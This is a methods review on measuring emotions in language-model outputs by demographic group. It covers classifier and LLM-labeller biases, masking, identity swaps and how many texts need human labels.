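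A classifier can also pass the significance test because its scores vary erratically. Among the anger systems with no significant gender difference, swapping the gender changed the score by about 0.04 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. In systems that consistently gave women higher scores, the change was less than 0.02. Most of the systems that passed also did poorly on ordinary tweets. Choosing a classifier because it shows "no significant bias" could therefore mean choosing one with larger errors that cancel out on these templates but may not on a model's stories.

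Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple system that learned only from individual words in the training tweets. It gave slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, the opposite of what most systems did. The training tweets alone therefore probably do not explain the pattern in most systems. Many teams also used emotion word lists and models trained on other text. These may have supplied the associations, but the effects of the different sources cannot be separated in the competition results.

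### Emotion classifiers built on pretrained models

Kadan and colleagues repeated the test on a newer kind of classifier, fine-tuning BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 on the competition tweets to label texts as anger, fear, joy or sadness. They tested them on sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a smaller set of templates, and crowd workers' sentences about stereotypes. They edited the last set so that the two sentences in each pair differed only in the group they mentioned.

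Some swaps changed the label. "Men know how to drive" was labeled joy, and "Women know how to drive" was labeled fear. Neither sentence expresses either emotion, but the classifiers had no neutral label and had to choose one of four emotions. The sentences contain almost no other evidence, so the identity term could easily decide the result. A classifier with a neutral label might label both sentences the same way.

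The labels changed most often for religion. The next table compares the crowd workers' sentences about Christians and Muslims. For each emotion, it gives the smaller of the two groups' shares divided by the larger, so a value of 1 means equal shares.

| Underlying model | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .92 | .86 | .46 | .67 |
| GPT-2 | .60 | .88 | .55 | .47 |
| XLNet | .83 | .81 | .86 | .53 |
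| T5 | .97 | .78 | .62 | .50 |

Kadan and colleagues treat any ratio below .80 as bias, but there were only 104 sentences per religion, and some labels were probably rare. BERT's ratio for joy, for example, could come from five sentences in one group and eleven in the other. Labels changed less for race and gender. BERT's ratios fell below .80 on three emotions for race, and T5's on two for gender, but all other race and gender ratios were at least .80.

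The scores often changed even when the label did not. Four emotions, four classifiers and eleven comparisons between groups gave 176 significance tests at the 5% level, so about nine would be significant by chance. Many more were significant, some with very small p-values. On the crowd workers' sentences, the GPT-2 classifier gave clearly higher fear scores for Muslims than for Christians, and the T5 classifier gave higher anger scores for African Americans than for European Americans.

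The other classifiers did not all share these effects. XLNet and T5 showed no significant difference in fear between Christians and Muslims, and BERT showed none in anger between the racial groups. All four learned from the same labelled tweets, so the tweets alone cannot explain the differences between them. A researcher cannot assume that an effect in one classifier exists in another, even if both learned from the same data.

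### Politicians' names in a Polish model

Removing the suspected texts from the training data and retraining the classifier gives stronger evidence about where an effect comes from. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) did this in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*. They had trained a model on Polish political posts that 20 psychology students had rated for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The test used only the positivity score, so its results concern sentiment, not individual emotions.

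The researchers gave the model the bare names of 24 well-known politicians. A name expresses no emotion, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a regression on 22 of the politicians, party and gender together explained 67% of the variation. Members of the centrist opposition coalition scored 5.8 points higher than members of the right-wing ruling coalition.

They then removed the 459 training texts that mentioned any of these politicians, less than 6% of the total, and trained a second model. The gap between the two coalitions fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. It also fell when the names appeared inside sentences, from 3.7 to 0.9 points in neutral sentences and from 2.3 to 0.8 in political ones. None of the differences between parties and genders taken together remained statistically significant at the 5% level, but a test with only 22 politicians could easily miss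 a moderate effect.

Plisiecki and colleagues think the annotators let their own politics influence their ratings. The experiment shows that much of the effect came from the removed texts, but the content of those texts could also be the cause. If posts about the ruling coalition were mostly complaints, a model could learn from accurate ratings to give lower scores to the names of coalition politicians. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that the average rating of the posts mentioning a politician did not explain the score for the name. But the same annotators produced those ratings, so the average would reflect any political bias as well as the tone of the posts.

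Either way, they advise against deleting texts as a remedy. Deletion cannot remove what the underlying language model learned earlier, and finding every relevant mention is hard. For example, the most frequently mentioned politician, Jarosław Kaczyński, had a twin brother who was president, and tweets about the brother remained in the training data.

Politicians' names affected the scores less in sentences with stronger language. The standard deviation of the scores across politicians was 4.4 points in neutral sentences and 1.3 in political sentences with words such as "support" or "against". Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found somewhat larger average gender differences in sentences without emotion words. Identity terms may therefore distort scores more in a chatbot's calm, factual answers than in openly angry text.

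### Artificial sentences can create and hide differences

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that template sentences can themselves produce differences between groups. They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentiment, rather than emotion, as negative, neutral or positive. They then scored three sets of templates filled with words for six racial and ethnic groups. One set consisted of neutral job descriptions, such as what a "White cartoonist" does, so any label other than neutral was an error.

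Many of the models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all six groups. On two of the three template sets, every or nearly every model also wrongly labelled them as positive less often than average. Language models asked for the sentiment directly, without fine-tuning, showed a similar pattern. Few people would expect language models to be especially biased against White people, and Kohankhaki and colleagues think the templates caused this pattern. American writers often mention a person's race when the person is not White but leave it out when the person is. "A White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and "White" may appear in a model's training text mostly in arguments about race.

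This explanation, which linguists would describe in terms of markedness, is plausible but untested. The researchers found similar patterns for "heterosexual" and for men, groups that writers also tend to leave unstated. Testing it properly would require training a language model from scratch on text that names every group equally consistently, which they considered too expensive. The problem may be shrinking. Averaged over the three template sets, the largest difference between two groups in the rate of wrongly assigned negative-sentiment labels was 21 percentage points for the larger Llama 2 model and 2 points for Llama 3.

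The objection applies differently when testing an emotion classifier. If a language model's stories contain the phrase "a white woman", and the classifier labels calm sentences with that phrase as angry, the errors will affect the study whatever their cause. But if the stories mention race only when the woman is Black, a test with "white" in every sentence measures an error that seldom occurs. The relevant test then compares "a Black woman" with "a woman". Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing versions with and without the term, or with a neutral placeholder. They caution that "a CEO" does not simply mean a White CEO, so the version without the term does not represent one group.

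Templates can also miss differences between groups. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, some templates contain emotion words that nearly determine the label, so "This man made me feel angry" is likely to be labelled angry whoever the man is. On those sentences, the classifiers that Kadan and colleagues built gave men and women nearly equal shares of each label, with ratios of at least .95, but T5 showed much larger differences on the crowd workers' sentences. The best sentences for a swap test are therefore ones taken from the outputs under study.

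If swapping the group term in a natural sentence changes its anger score from 0.45 to 0.55, the test shows that the term affects the score, but not which score is closer to what readers would say. The swap can also change the sentence's meaning. "The police stopped the Black driver for the third time that week" may reasonably suggest more anger or fear to a reader than the same sentence about a white driver. People therefore need to read at least some of the pairs before treating every difference as a classifier error.

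### What masking removes and what it leaves

The usual remedy is masking, or replacing identity terms before scoring the text. Dhamala and colleagues did this in *BOLD*, using "Person" and "XYZ" as replacements. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes masking as a way to keep names and identifiers from directly confounding the metric.

Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) introduced the HolisticBias dataset in *I'm sorry to hear that*. The dataset combines nearly 600 descriptors, such as "Deaf" and "Catholic", with 26 templates to make about 460,000 sentences that a user might say to a chatbot. The researchers scored chatbots' replies with a classifier of 217 conversational styles, such as "Empathetic" and "Solemn", which are related to emotions but not the same. Before classifying the text, they replaced every descriptor with "left-handed", so that the classifier's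 input would contain the same description for every group.

Masking descriptors suits this design because much of the bias was in other parts of the reply. When a user mentioned being hard of hearing, the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 began its answer with "I'm sorry to hear that". That sentence contains no descriptor, so masking doesn't remove the misplaced sympathy. Styles related to sympathy contributed most to the measured differences between descriptors for the larger BlenderBot model.

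Masking is less tidy in a story. Here is an invented output for the bank prompt:

> Latoya, a Black woman from Atlanta, went to the bank after church. The clerk asked for her ID twice. Her knuckles went white, but she smiled. "He been doing that," she told her sister.

A program that replaces names and racial terms in the style of *BOLD* would produce this:

> Person, a XYZ woman from Atlanta, went to the bank after church. The clerk asked for her ID twice. Her knuckles went XYZ, but she smiled. "He been doing that," she told her sister.

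Masking has removed the name and the word "Black", but "woman", "she" and "her" still show the gender. The city, the church and the repeated request for ID may also be associated with race, and the last sentence still contains AAVE. If any of these distorts a classifier's scores, it will do so in the masked text too. The program has also replaced "white" in the description of her knuckles, removing the clearest sign that she was upset. By contrast, leaving in first names such as Joy and Hope may raise the score for an emotion that nobody in the story feels.

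Masking can also remove the bias a researcher wants to find. It turns "Don't be such a Karen", which uses a name as an insult, into the nonsensical "Don't be such a Person". If "Black" is masked in "She was tired of being followed around shops because she was Black", the sentence loses the reason for her frustration. If a model writes many such sentences about one group, masking could make its stories look calmer than they are.

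Masking may make a sentence odd enough to cause new errors. The regard classifier in *BOLD* was trained on sentences containing "XYZ", but tweets used to train an emotion classifier probably include few sentences like "Person smiled at the clerk". For a GoEmotions classifier, the placeholders from its own training data are a better choice. Even a familiar mask can affect groups unequally if their texts contain different numbers of masked terms. If the stories mention race four times when the woman is Black and once when she is white, the mask appears four times as often in the stories about Black women.

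*Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction* (Plisiecki, 2026) tested a much stronger form of masking called semantic blinding. The model receives an emotional value for each word and the grammatical links between the words, but not the words themselves. When tested on the same Polish politicians, the model showed no significant effect of party or gender, although these explained between 8% and 14% of the variation in its scores. The estimates were imprecise, so they do not rule out remaining bias. The word values could also carry bias, since a value that is too negative for "Muslim" would still enter the model.

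Blinding also made the model less accurate. For six emotions in GoEmotions, average precision was 17 percentage points lower than for an ordinary fine-tuned model, and recall was 21 points lower. The model also handled grammar crudely. It rated "I am happy, and tall" at .69 for positivity and "I am happy, and not tall" at .43, although the speaker's height has no bearing on their happiness. Replacing a biased classifier with this one could reduce errors about groups but add errors about negation.

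### Scoring both versions

Since neither version of the text is safe on its own, a researcher should score both and report both results. The list of terms to replace should be fixed before any scoring, and someone should check a sample of the replacements for mistakes like the white knuckles. The classifier, threshold and set of texts must be the same for both versions. For the 500 stories per group in the bank example, the results might look like this:

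| | Black women, labelled angry | White women, labelled angry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 90 (18.0%) | 60 (12.0%) | 6.0 points |
| Masked text | 68 (13.6%) | 58 (11.6%) | 2.0 points |

Masking the identity terms removes four of the six points, but the totals do not show why. Suppose that 26 of the stories about Black women lost the angry label and 4 gained it, while 5 of those about white women lost it and 3 gained it. Only these 38 stories need close reading. If people find no anger in 22 of the 26 that lost the label, the classifier was mostly reacting to the terms. If they find real anger that depended on a masked word, masking has hidden that anger from the classifier.

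The classifier's scores may still depend on dialect, topic or a word missing from the masking list, so a difference that stays at six points after masking is not necessarily real. Masking can also increase the difference. If "white" raises the anger score more than "Black" does, the scores for the unmasked text understate how much angrier the stories about Black women are.

Where the sentences allow it, the researcher can also swap the groups' terms and score the stories again, so that the story about Latoya becomes one about Heather, "a white woman from Atlanta". This avoids nonsense words and keeps the number of identity terms the same. If the classifier now labels the other set of stories angry, the term is causing the label. If it still labels the original set angry, something else in the text is responsible, and only human readers can judge whether that is anger.

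## Using a large language model to label emotions instead

Masking and swapping change the texts that a classifier scores. A researcher can also replace the classifier with an LLM labeller, a large language model prompted to label emotions. The prompt might be "Does this story portray its main character as angry? Answer yes or no."

Using a large language model to label emotions has several practical advantages. The prompt can specify whose emotion to label, so if a clerk shouts at Denise, the model need not label Denise as angry. Researchers can use any set of labels without collecting new training data. A modern model can also read a long chatbot answer all at once, whereas BERT is limited to 512 tokens. The model can also write a reason for each label.

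### Accuracy without training data

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that LLM labellers are accurate. It compares two encoders with GPT-6 Luna, a small Qwen model and three "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a fixed list. Every system had to choose between joy, sadness, anger and fear on ten social media datasets in five languages.

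GPT-6 Luna and the two best decision models were not trained on the labelled data, but on average they scored only about 0.01 F1 below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset. The fine-tuned encoder won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, the largest dataset. The three systems scored 0.08 to 0.15 higher than encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset. This second comparison is closer to the conditions of a bias study, because few researchers have thousands of labelled stories about women at banks. Most would download a public emotion model, and the three systems beat the strongest of those by about 0.06.

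However, the test included only texts that expressed one of the four emotions, so it measured how well a system distinguishes anger from sadness, but not how often the system finds anger in a calm text. That second error is the one most likely to create a false difference between groups.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four language models label 2,000 GoEmotions comments, including neutral ones, 40 times each, and compared the results with the original raters' choices. GPT-5.4 mini chose disapproval 18 percentage points more often than the raters did, anger 7 points more often and neutral 12 points less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B also overused disapproval and anger. The excess is probably partly due to the models choosing several labels per comment, while the raters' shares had to add up to 1.

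The models matched the raters well on gratitude, with rank correlations of .63 to .76 across comments, but much less well on anger (.30 to .36). The correlation between how divided the raters were and how much a model's answers varied was lower still, at .20 to .24, compared with .47 for a RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on GoEmotions. The encoder may have had an unfair advantage, because Inoshita and colleagues describe sampling from the whole dataset, which includes the comments the encoder was trained on. Even so, a researcher cannot assume that an LLM labeller will give inconsistent answers when a text is ambiguous.

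### When the prompt states the group

The prompt given to an LLM labeller can state a demographic group, or the text being labelled can suggest one through a name, a dialect or an identity term. Most audits of emotion labels have tested prompts that state the group, usually by telling the model to answer as a member of it.

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, used 7,586 events that survey respondents said had made them feel a particular emotion. For each event, they told five language models to answer as a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. The models chose anger 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women, and sadness 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women.

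Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had Llama 2 13B choose from the seven emotions in the survey, then compared its choices with the emotions people had reported feeling.

| Persona | Anger, precision | Anger, recall | Sadness, precision | Sadness, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | .51 | .93 | .85 | .88 |
| Woman | .81 | .49 | .46 | .98 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the model's anger labels to the survey's. That ratio was about 1.8 when the model answered as a man and 0.6 when it answered as a woman, so for the same events the model chose anger three times as often when answering as a man.

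Larger and newer models than Llama 2 have shown similar problems. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 405B on scenarios that GPT-4o had written to convey 135 emotions without naming them. The model completed sentences such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". Without a persona, it chose the right one of six broad categories 87.1% of the time. With an Asian persona, it often labelled anger, fear and sadness as shame, and with a Hindu persona it often labelled negative emotions as guilt. With a physically disabled persona, it chose frustration for 26.5% of all scenarios. It also mistook sadness for anger more often with Black personas than with White ones. The reference label was only the emotion GPT-4o had been told to write about, but the model was given the same scenarios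 for every persona, so bad labels cannot explain the differences between personas.

Okawa and colleagues also asked 60 people to label one scenario per emotion word. Black participants, like the Black personas, more often mislabeled fear as anger. With only 16 Black participants, this is weak evidence that the model was reproducing a real pattern. Even if it reproduced the pattern accurately, changing the persona to match the group under study would make it a poor measuring tool, because the same story could get a different label for each group.

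Even a labeller that keeps one persona throughout may report stronger emotions for people who share its assigned group. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, varied both the labeller's persona and the group of the person described. Four open models rated the intensity of the emotion in 6,050 events, usually from 0 to 100. They generally gave higher ratings when the persona and the person described shared a race or ethnicity, nationality or religion. For race and ethnicity, Llama 3.1 8B's ratings were about 27 points higher on average when the two matched. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B, and sometimes reversed for religion.

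Some researchers state the writer's demographics in the prompt to try to make the labels more accurate. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of seven attributes, such as age, gender and religion, on the survey events used in *Angry Men, Sad Women*. The best prompts raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 3.8 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. But every demographic prompt made Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-R1 7B less accurate. Choosing the best of the 127 combinations after testing them also makes the gains look larger than they would be on new texts.

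The easiest precaution is to tell the labeller neither the group nor the prompt that produced the text. The labeller then can't react to an old man's age if the chatbot's answer to him contains no trace of it. The results above may also overstate the problem for texts that name an emotion. The survey events and GPT-4o's scenarios mostly leave the feeling unstated, so the model has much more reason to rely on a group stereotype than it would with a sentence like "She was furious."

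### When the text reveals the group

Hiding a writer's demographic group from the model does not help when the text reveals it. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages written in both African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and standard American English. Every model labelled the AAVE versions as angry more often, by 15.3 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant for nine of the models.

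GPT-4o-mini made a similar error on the tweets in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, but those AAVE and GAE tweets differed in content, which could explain the error. Törnberg's pairs match in meaning, so they show that dialect affects the label, but they have no human labels to show which label is right. Törnberg also created the AAVE versions by applying a list of dialect features, so they may not read like natural AAVE.

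A second experiment changed only the first name in 211 short biographies. On average, the models labelled people with typically Black names as aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often than people with typically White names, though the difference was significant for only one model. This effect is far smaller than the dialect effect, but a story may use a name throughout and dialect only occasionally. Suppose every bank story contains a name typical of the character's race, and 10% of those about Black women contain AAVE. If Törnberg's averages applied, names would add 1.2 points to the reported difference and dialect about 1.5, together almost half of the six points. This estimate is rough because aggressiveness is not the same as anger.

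The nine language models that Smirnov and colleagues tested made more errors on men's posts than on women's. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) paired descriptions of emotional events with neutral photographs of faces. Four open models reproduced racial stereotypes about emotion whether the text or the image indicated race, and the effect of text was particularly noticeable.

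### Two methods from hate speech research

Two recent studies of hate speech labelling used methods that could also help emotion researchers. Neither study tested emotion labels, so their effect sizes do not apply to emotion labelling.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) compared the reasons models give for labelling sentences that differ only in the group they mention. They filled 421 templates with seven groups and asked four models for a label and a reason. All four had a balanced accuracy above .95, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates for which it missed the version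 about women.

Wang and Song added a clearer definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but it did not solve the problem. Hy4's excess errors for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its excess errors for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition did not mention immigrants and the model applied it as if it excluded them.

An emotion study could apply the same test to swapped bank stories. If the model's stated reason for labelling Latoya angry is that she asked for the manager, but its reason for not labelling Heather angry is that asking for the manager is assertive, it has used different criteria for the same behaviour. Matching reasons would be less informative, because a stated reason may not reflect how the model reached its label. Törnberg notes that models' justifications for their labels rarely mention the influence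 of identity cues.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses Rasch models to separate a labeller's general strictness from its treatment of particular groups. A Rasch model explains each rating by how hateful the comment is, how extreme the question is, and how readily the labeller calls anything hateful, all measured on one scale. An extra term for each pairing of labeller and target group shows whether the labeller judges comments about that group by a different standard.

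They applied this to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 5,990 comments about 14 groups. Of the 126 extra terms, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their general strictness predicted, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely than predicted to find hatefulness and the less capable ones more likely, so greater capability changed the direction of the error but did not remove it.

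The number 82 does not show how large the errors were, since thousands of ratings can make even a small difference significant. The scores for the comments came from human raters, so a significant term shows that a model differs from those raters, who may have had biases of their own. An emotion study would need human ratings of many texts about each group to fit this kind of statistical model.

These results also don't show how the newest models perform across groups. The group comparisons above used earlier models, and Piccolo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna for average accuracy but not for differences between groups.

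### Prompts, refusals and silent updates

A fine-tuned classifier gives a text the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, but an LLM labeller's answer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Rewording the question or reordering the options changed the F1 of the best systems in Piccolo and colleagues' comparison by only about 0.01, but the difference between groups could still change. When Hou and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to follow its persona more strictly, its rating gap for nationality rose from 2.4 standard deviations to 3.8.

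The order of questions and answers can also affect the labels. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to label comments as hateful. To account for answer order, AlDahoul and colleagues showed their three response options in all six possible orders and kept an answer only if at least four runs gave it. A researcher who does this should count the discarded texts in each group, because excluding ambiguous texts more often from one group can create a difference between groups.

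Refusals can do the same. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, models sometimes refused to answer, particularly for women. In Törnberg's name experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable answers only 69.6% of the time, largely because of safety filtering on questions about negative traits. In the dialect experiment, three Gemini models returned usable answers between 75% and 80% of the time.

Suppose that 100 of the 500 bank stories in each group are angry, and that a labeller is right whenever it answers. If it refuses 40 of the angry stories about Black women because they contain racist insults, it will label 60 of the remaining 460 as angry, or 13%, compared with 20% for white women. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the refusals. Counting all the refused stories as calm gives 12% for Black women, and counting them all as angry gives 20%, so the missing labels could change the result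 by up to eight points.

Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues warn that outsiders do not know when or how closed models such as GPT-4 are updated, so they reported when they collected their data. If a researcher labels the stories about Black women in March and those about white women in June, an update in between can create a false difference between the groups. Labeling all the stories in random order prevents this within one study. For later comparisons, the researcher should use a dated version of the model where one exists, save every answer, and relabel a fixed set of texts to check for changes.

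### When the labeller resembles the model it judges

A language model that associates Black women with anger may write that a Black customer "demanded" to see the manager and a white customer "asked". A labeller with the same association could exaggerate this real difference in wording by labelling the Black customer as angry even where human readers see only firmness. Shared assumptions can also hide a difference. If both models treat a woman's tears as an ordinary response to bad news, the labeller may overlook sadness that readers would notice.

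Using a labeller from another company reduces the most obvious overlap but does not guarantee that its errors are independent. In Wang and Song's study, four models from different developers all mislabelled the same 26 hate speech examples, 9.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. Most of these examples were insults aimed at individuals, so the figure does not measure a shared bias against a group, but it shows that agreement between several language models is weak evidence that a label is correct. Only human readers who do not know which model wrote the stories can provide an independent check.

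### Choosing between them

A fine-tuned classifier is better when the researcher has labelled texts similar to the outputs, or needs to be able to repeat the same measurement for years. Inoshita and colleagues also recommend one when suitable training data exist and the study needs to reflect disagreement among readers. An LLM labeller is more useful for long answers, new label sets, languages with little training data, and questions about which character feels an emotion. Running an open model on the researcher's own computers avoids unannounced updates, but Piccolo and colleagues found their small Qwen model clearly unstable across prompts, so the researcher would need to test several wordings.

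To compare two groups, it is better to use a model with similar error rates for both than one with a higher average F1 but a wide gap between the groups' error rates.

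## Checking the classifier on the texts to be measured

Published scores for a classifier rarely show whether it makes the same errors for both groups in a study, so the researcher has to have people label some of the texts and compare their labels with the classifier's. After that, the classifier, the label list and the threshold or prompt should stay fixed, since all of them affect the error rates.

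### Sampling the actual outputs

The check needs a random sample of the outputs under study from each group. For the bank stories, a researcher would draw one sample from the 500 stories about Black women and another from the 500 about white women. Choosing clear examples by hand would leave out the ambiguous stories, which are probably the ones the classifier most often gets wrong.

A classifier needs to be tested on the texts it will measure, even if it scores well on human-written tweets or Reddit comments. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) trained BERT to recognise ten categories, including anger, joy and sarcasm, in human-written English texts. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then wrote 60,000 tweets, each meant to convey one of the categories without naming it. The classifier's average F1 was .77 on the human texts and .18 on the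 generated ones. A classifier trained on the generated tweets scored .77 on generated texts and .21 on human ones.

A typical bias study might see a smaller drop. The reference label for each generated tweet was the emotion Alsadhan had requested, so a tweet that failed to convey it counted as the classifier's mistake. The ban on naming the emotion also removed the easiest clues. And the human examples of irony and sarcasm came from separate datasets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those datasets instead of irony and sarcasm themselves. But even if these problems explain much of the drop, the .77 is very weak evidence of how the classifier performs on a language model's text.

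*Narrative Flattening* (2026), which compares human short stories with continuations by language models, prepared its classifier more thoroughly than most studies do. The researchers retrained a GoEmotions classifier on 10,000 sentences of literary prose labelled by GPT-5.5 and tested it on 1,000 more. Three people also labelled 1,000 sentences, and their labels agreed fairly well with GPT-5.5's (kappa = .68). In the test, the classifier found only 52% of the sentences that expressed conflict. None of the test sentences came from a language model, but the paper argues that the classifier undercounts equally in human and generated text.

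The paper's comparison depends on this assumption. The classifier found conflict in about 20% of the sentences in human stories from *The New Yorker* and in about 7.5% of those written by the fully trained OLMo model. Its test results imply a false positive rate of about 4%. If that rate also holds for generated text, recall on that text would have to fall from 52% to about 15% to explain the whole difference. A fall that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the difference. Labelling a few hundred sentences from the model's continuations would have shown whether recall fell.

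### Whose judgement counts

The reference labels determine what counts as an error, so the researcher has to decide whose judgement they should represent.

Writers' own labels are the right standard for measuring what people felt as they wrote, but they can be impossible to infer from the text. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues posted a picture of a new pet with the words "He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. A language model's stories have no such labels, and the emotion named in a prompt is a poor substitute.

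Members of the community are better annotators when the texts contain a dialect or in-jokes that outsiders misread, which is why Dorn and colleagues used only AAVE speakers' labels for AAVE tweets. Outsiders' labels can also hide an error gap. The outsiders saw more disgust in those tweets than the AAVE speakers did, so a classifier that made the same mistake would appear correct if it were tested against the outsiders' labels.

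General readers are the right standard if the study is about how the public will understand a model's stories. If most readers find a character angry, the story may reinforce a stereotype even when AAVE speakers hear only teasing. A researcher who uses this standard should describe the result as anger perceived by a particular group, such as American adults. The choice between general readers and AAVE speakers often makes little difference for stories in standard English, but it can decide the result when characters speak AAVE.

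The same annotators should label both groups' texts. If AAVE speakers label one set and non-speakers the other, a difference in the annotators' habits looks like a difference between the texts. The researcher should mix the two groups' texts together, remove the prompts, and tell annotators whether to label the narrator's emotion or a character's.

A language model should not supply the reference labels, because any error it shares with the classifier would go unnoticed. Inoshita and colleagues warn against replacing human annotators in sensitive applications without carefully checking that the model's labels have the same distribution as people's.

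Researchers should also keep every annotator's label, not just the majority vote. Suppose three of five raters see anger in every story about one group, and two of five see it in every story about the other. A majority vote would label all of the first set angry and none of the second. The average share of raters who see anger is 60% for the first set and 40% for the second, which describes the small difference much better. If AAVE speakers and outsiders both label the texts, researchers can also report the classifier's error rates against each group's labels.

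### Error rates for each group

Overall accuracy can hide exactly the errors that matter. Suppose 5% of texts are fearful. A classifier that never detects fear then has the same 95% accuracy as one that finds every fearful text but also labels 50 of every 950 other texts fearful. If one classifier behaved the first way on group A and the second way on group B, the results for 1,000 texts per group would be:

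| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful texts | 50 | 50 |
| Fearful texts labelled fearful | 0 | 50 |
| Other texts labelled fearful | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Reported share of fearful texts | 0% | 10% |

The accuracy and the true prevalence are equal, but the classifier reports a ten-point difference.

Averaging over emotions also hides errors. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, GPT-4o-mini had almost the same average precision and recall on the AAVE-dense tweets as on the whole sample, despite its error gap for anger.

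The useful figures are the true positive rate and false positive rate for each emotion in each group, each with its counts and a 95% confidence interval. Readers can use the counts to calculate any other measure they need. TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that reporting F1 and similar measures does little to protect against bias from misclassification.

### How many texts to label

To estimate how many texts need labels, a researcher starts with the smallest error gap worth detecting. For false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the number of texts without the emotion that each group needs is approximately:

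n = 7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. For rates of 10% and 20%, the brackets contain 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 calm texts per group. If 20% of the texts are angry, a random sample must have about 250 texts per group to include that many calm ones. The same formula works for recall, with *n* as the number of angry texts.

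| Gap to detect | Relevant texts per group | Random sample per group if 20% are angry | Random sample per group if 5% are angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rates of 10% and 20% | 200 calm | 250 | 210 |
| False positive rates of 25% and 35% | 330 calm | 410 | 340 |
| False positive rates of 10% and 15% | 680 calm | 850 | 720 |
| Recall of 70% and 80% | 290 angry | 1,450 | 5,800 |

A ten-point gap is a reasonable target when the reported difference is large, but it is too wide for the bank example, where a gap of less than seven points could explain the whole result. A five-point target requires more than three times as many labels. A study with only 500 stories per group would do better to have people label them all instead of using a classifier. Classifiers save work when there are many thousands of outputs, or when researchers want to repeat the measurement on new models.

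Recall for a rare emotion is the rate that takes the most labels to measure, because most texts in a random sample do not express the emotion. Researchers can label fewer texts by sampling more heavily from those the classifier has flagged. Suppose people label all 90 stories about Black women that the classifier called angry and a random 100 of the other 410. They find anger in 60 of the flagged stories and 5 of the others. Each of those five stands for 4.1 stories, so the classifier probably missed about 20 angry stories. Its estimated recall is 60 / (60 + 20.5), or 75%. Without the weighting, recall would appear to be 60 / 65, or 92%.

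Even the weighted estimate is uncertain, because it depends on only five angry stories found among the 100. Chance variation in that number alone means recall could be anywhere from about 56% to 90%. Labelling more unflagged stories would narrow that range. Labelling only flagged stories would be worse, because it cannot reveal any anger the classifier missed.

### Testing with matched-meaning pairs

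Matched-meaning pairs are pairs of texts that are meant to say the same thing and differ only in dialect or in an identity term. The classifier should therefore give both versions the same scores. Identity-swap tests apply this to names and group terms. For dialect, people who speak both varieties have to rewrite the texts, and other speakers should check the rewrites.

Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) made pairs of this kind in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, but they measured sentiment, not emotion. They paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,019 AAVE tweets in GAE. They cut the last five words from each AAVE tweet and the matching part from its GAE version, then had GPT-2 continue the remaining text. They scored both the human endings and GPT-2's continuations from −1 to 1, using DistilBERT, a classifier trained on movie reviews, and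 the average of two other sentiment tools, VADER and TextBlob.

| Tool | Text | GAE | AAVE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Human endings | .0066 | −.1436 | .150 |
| DistilBERT | GPT-2 continuations | −.0399 | −.0769 | .037 |
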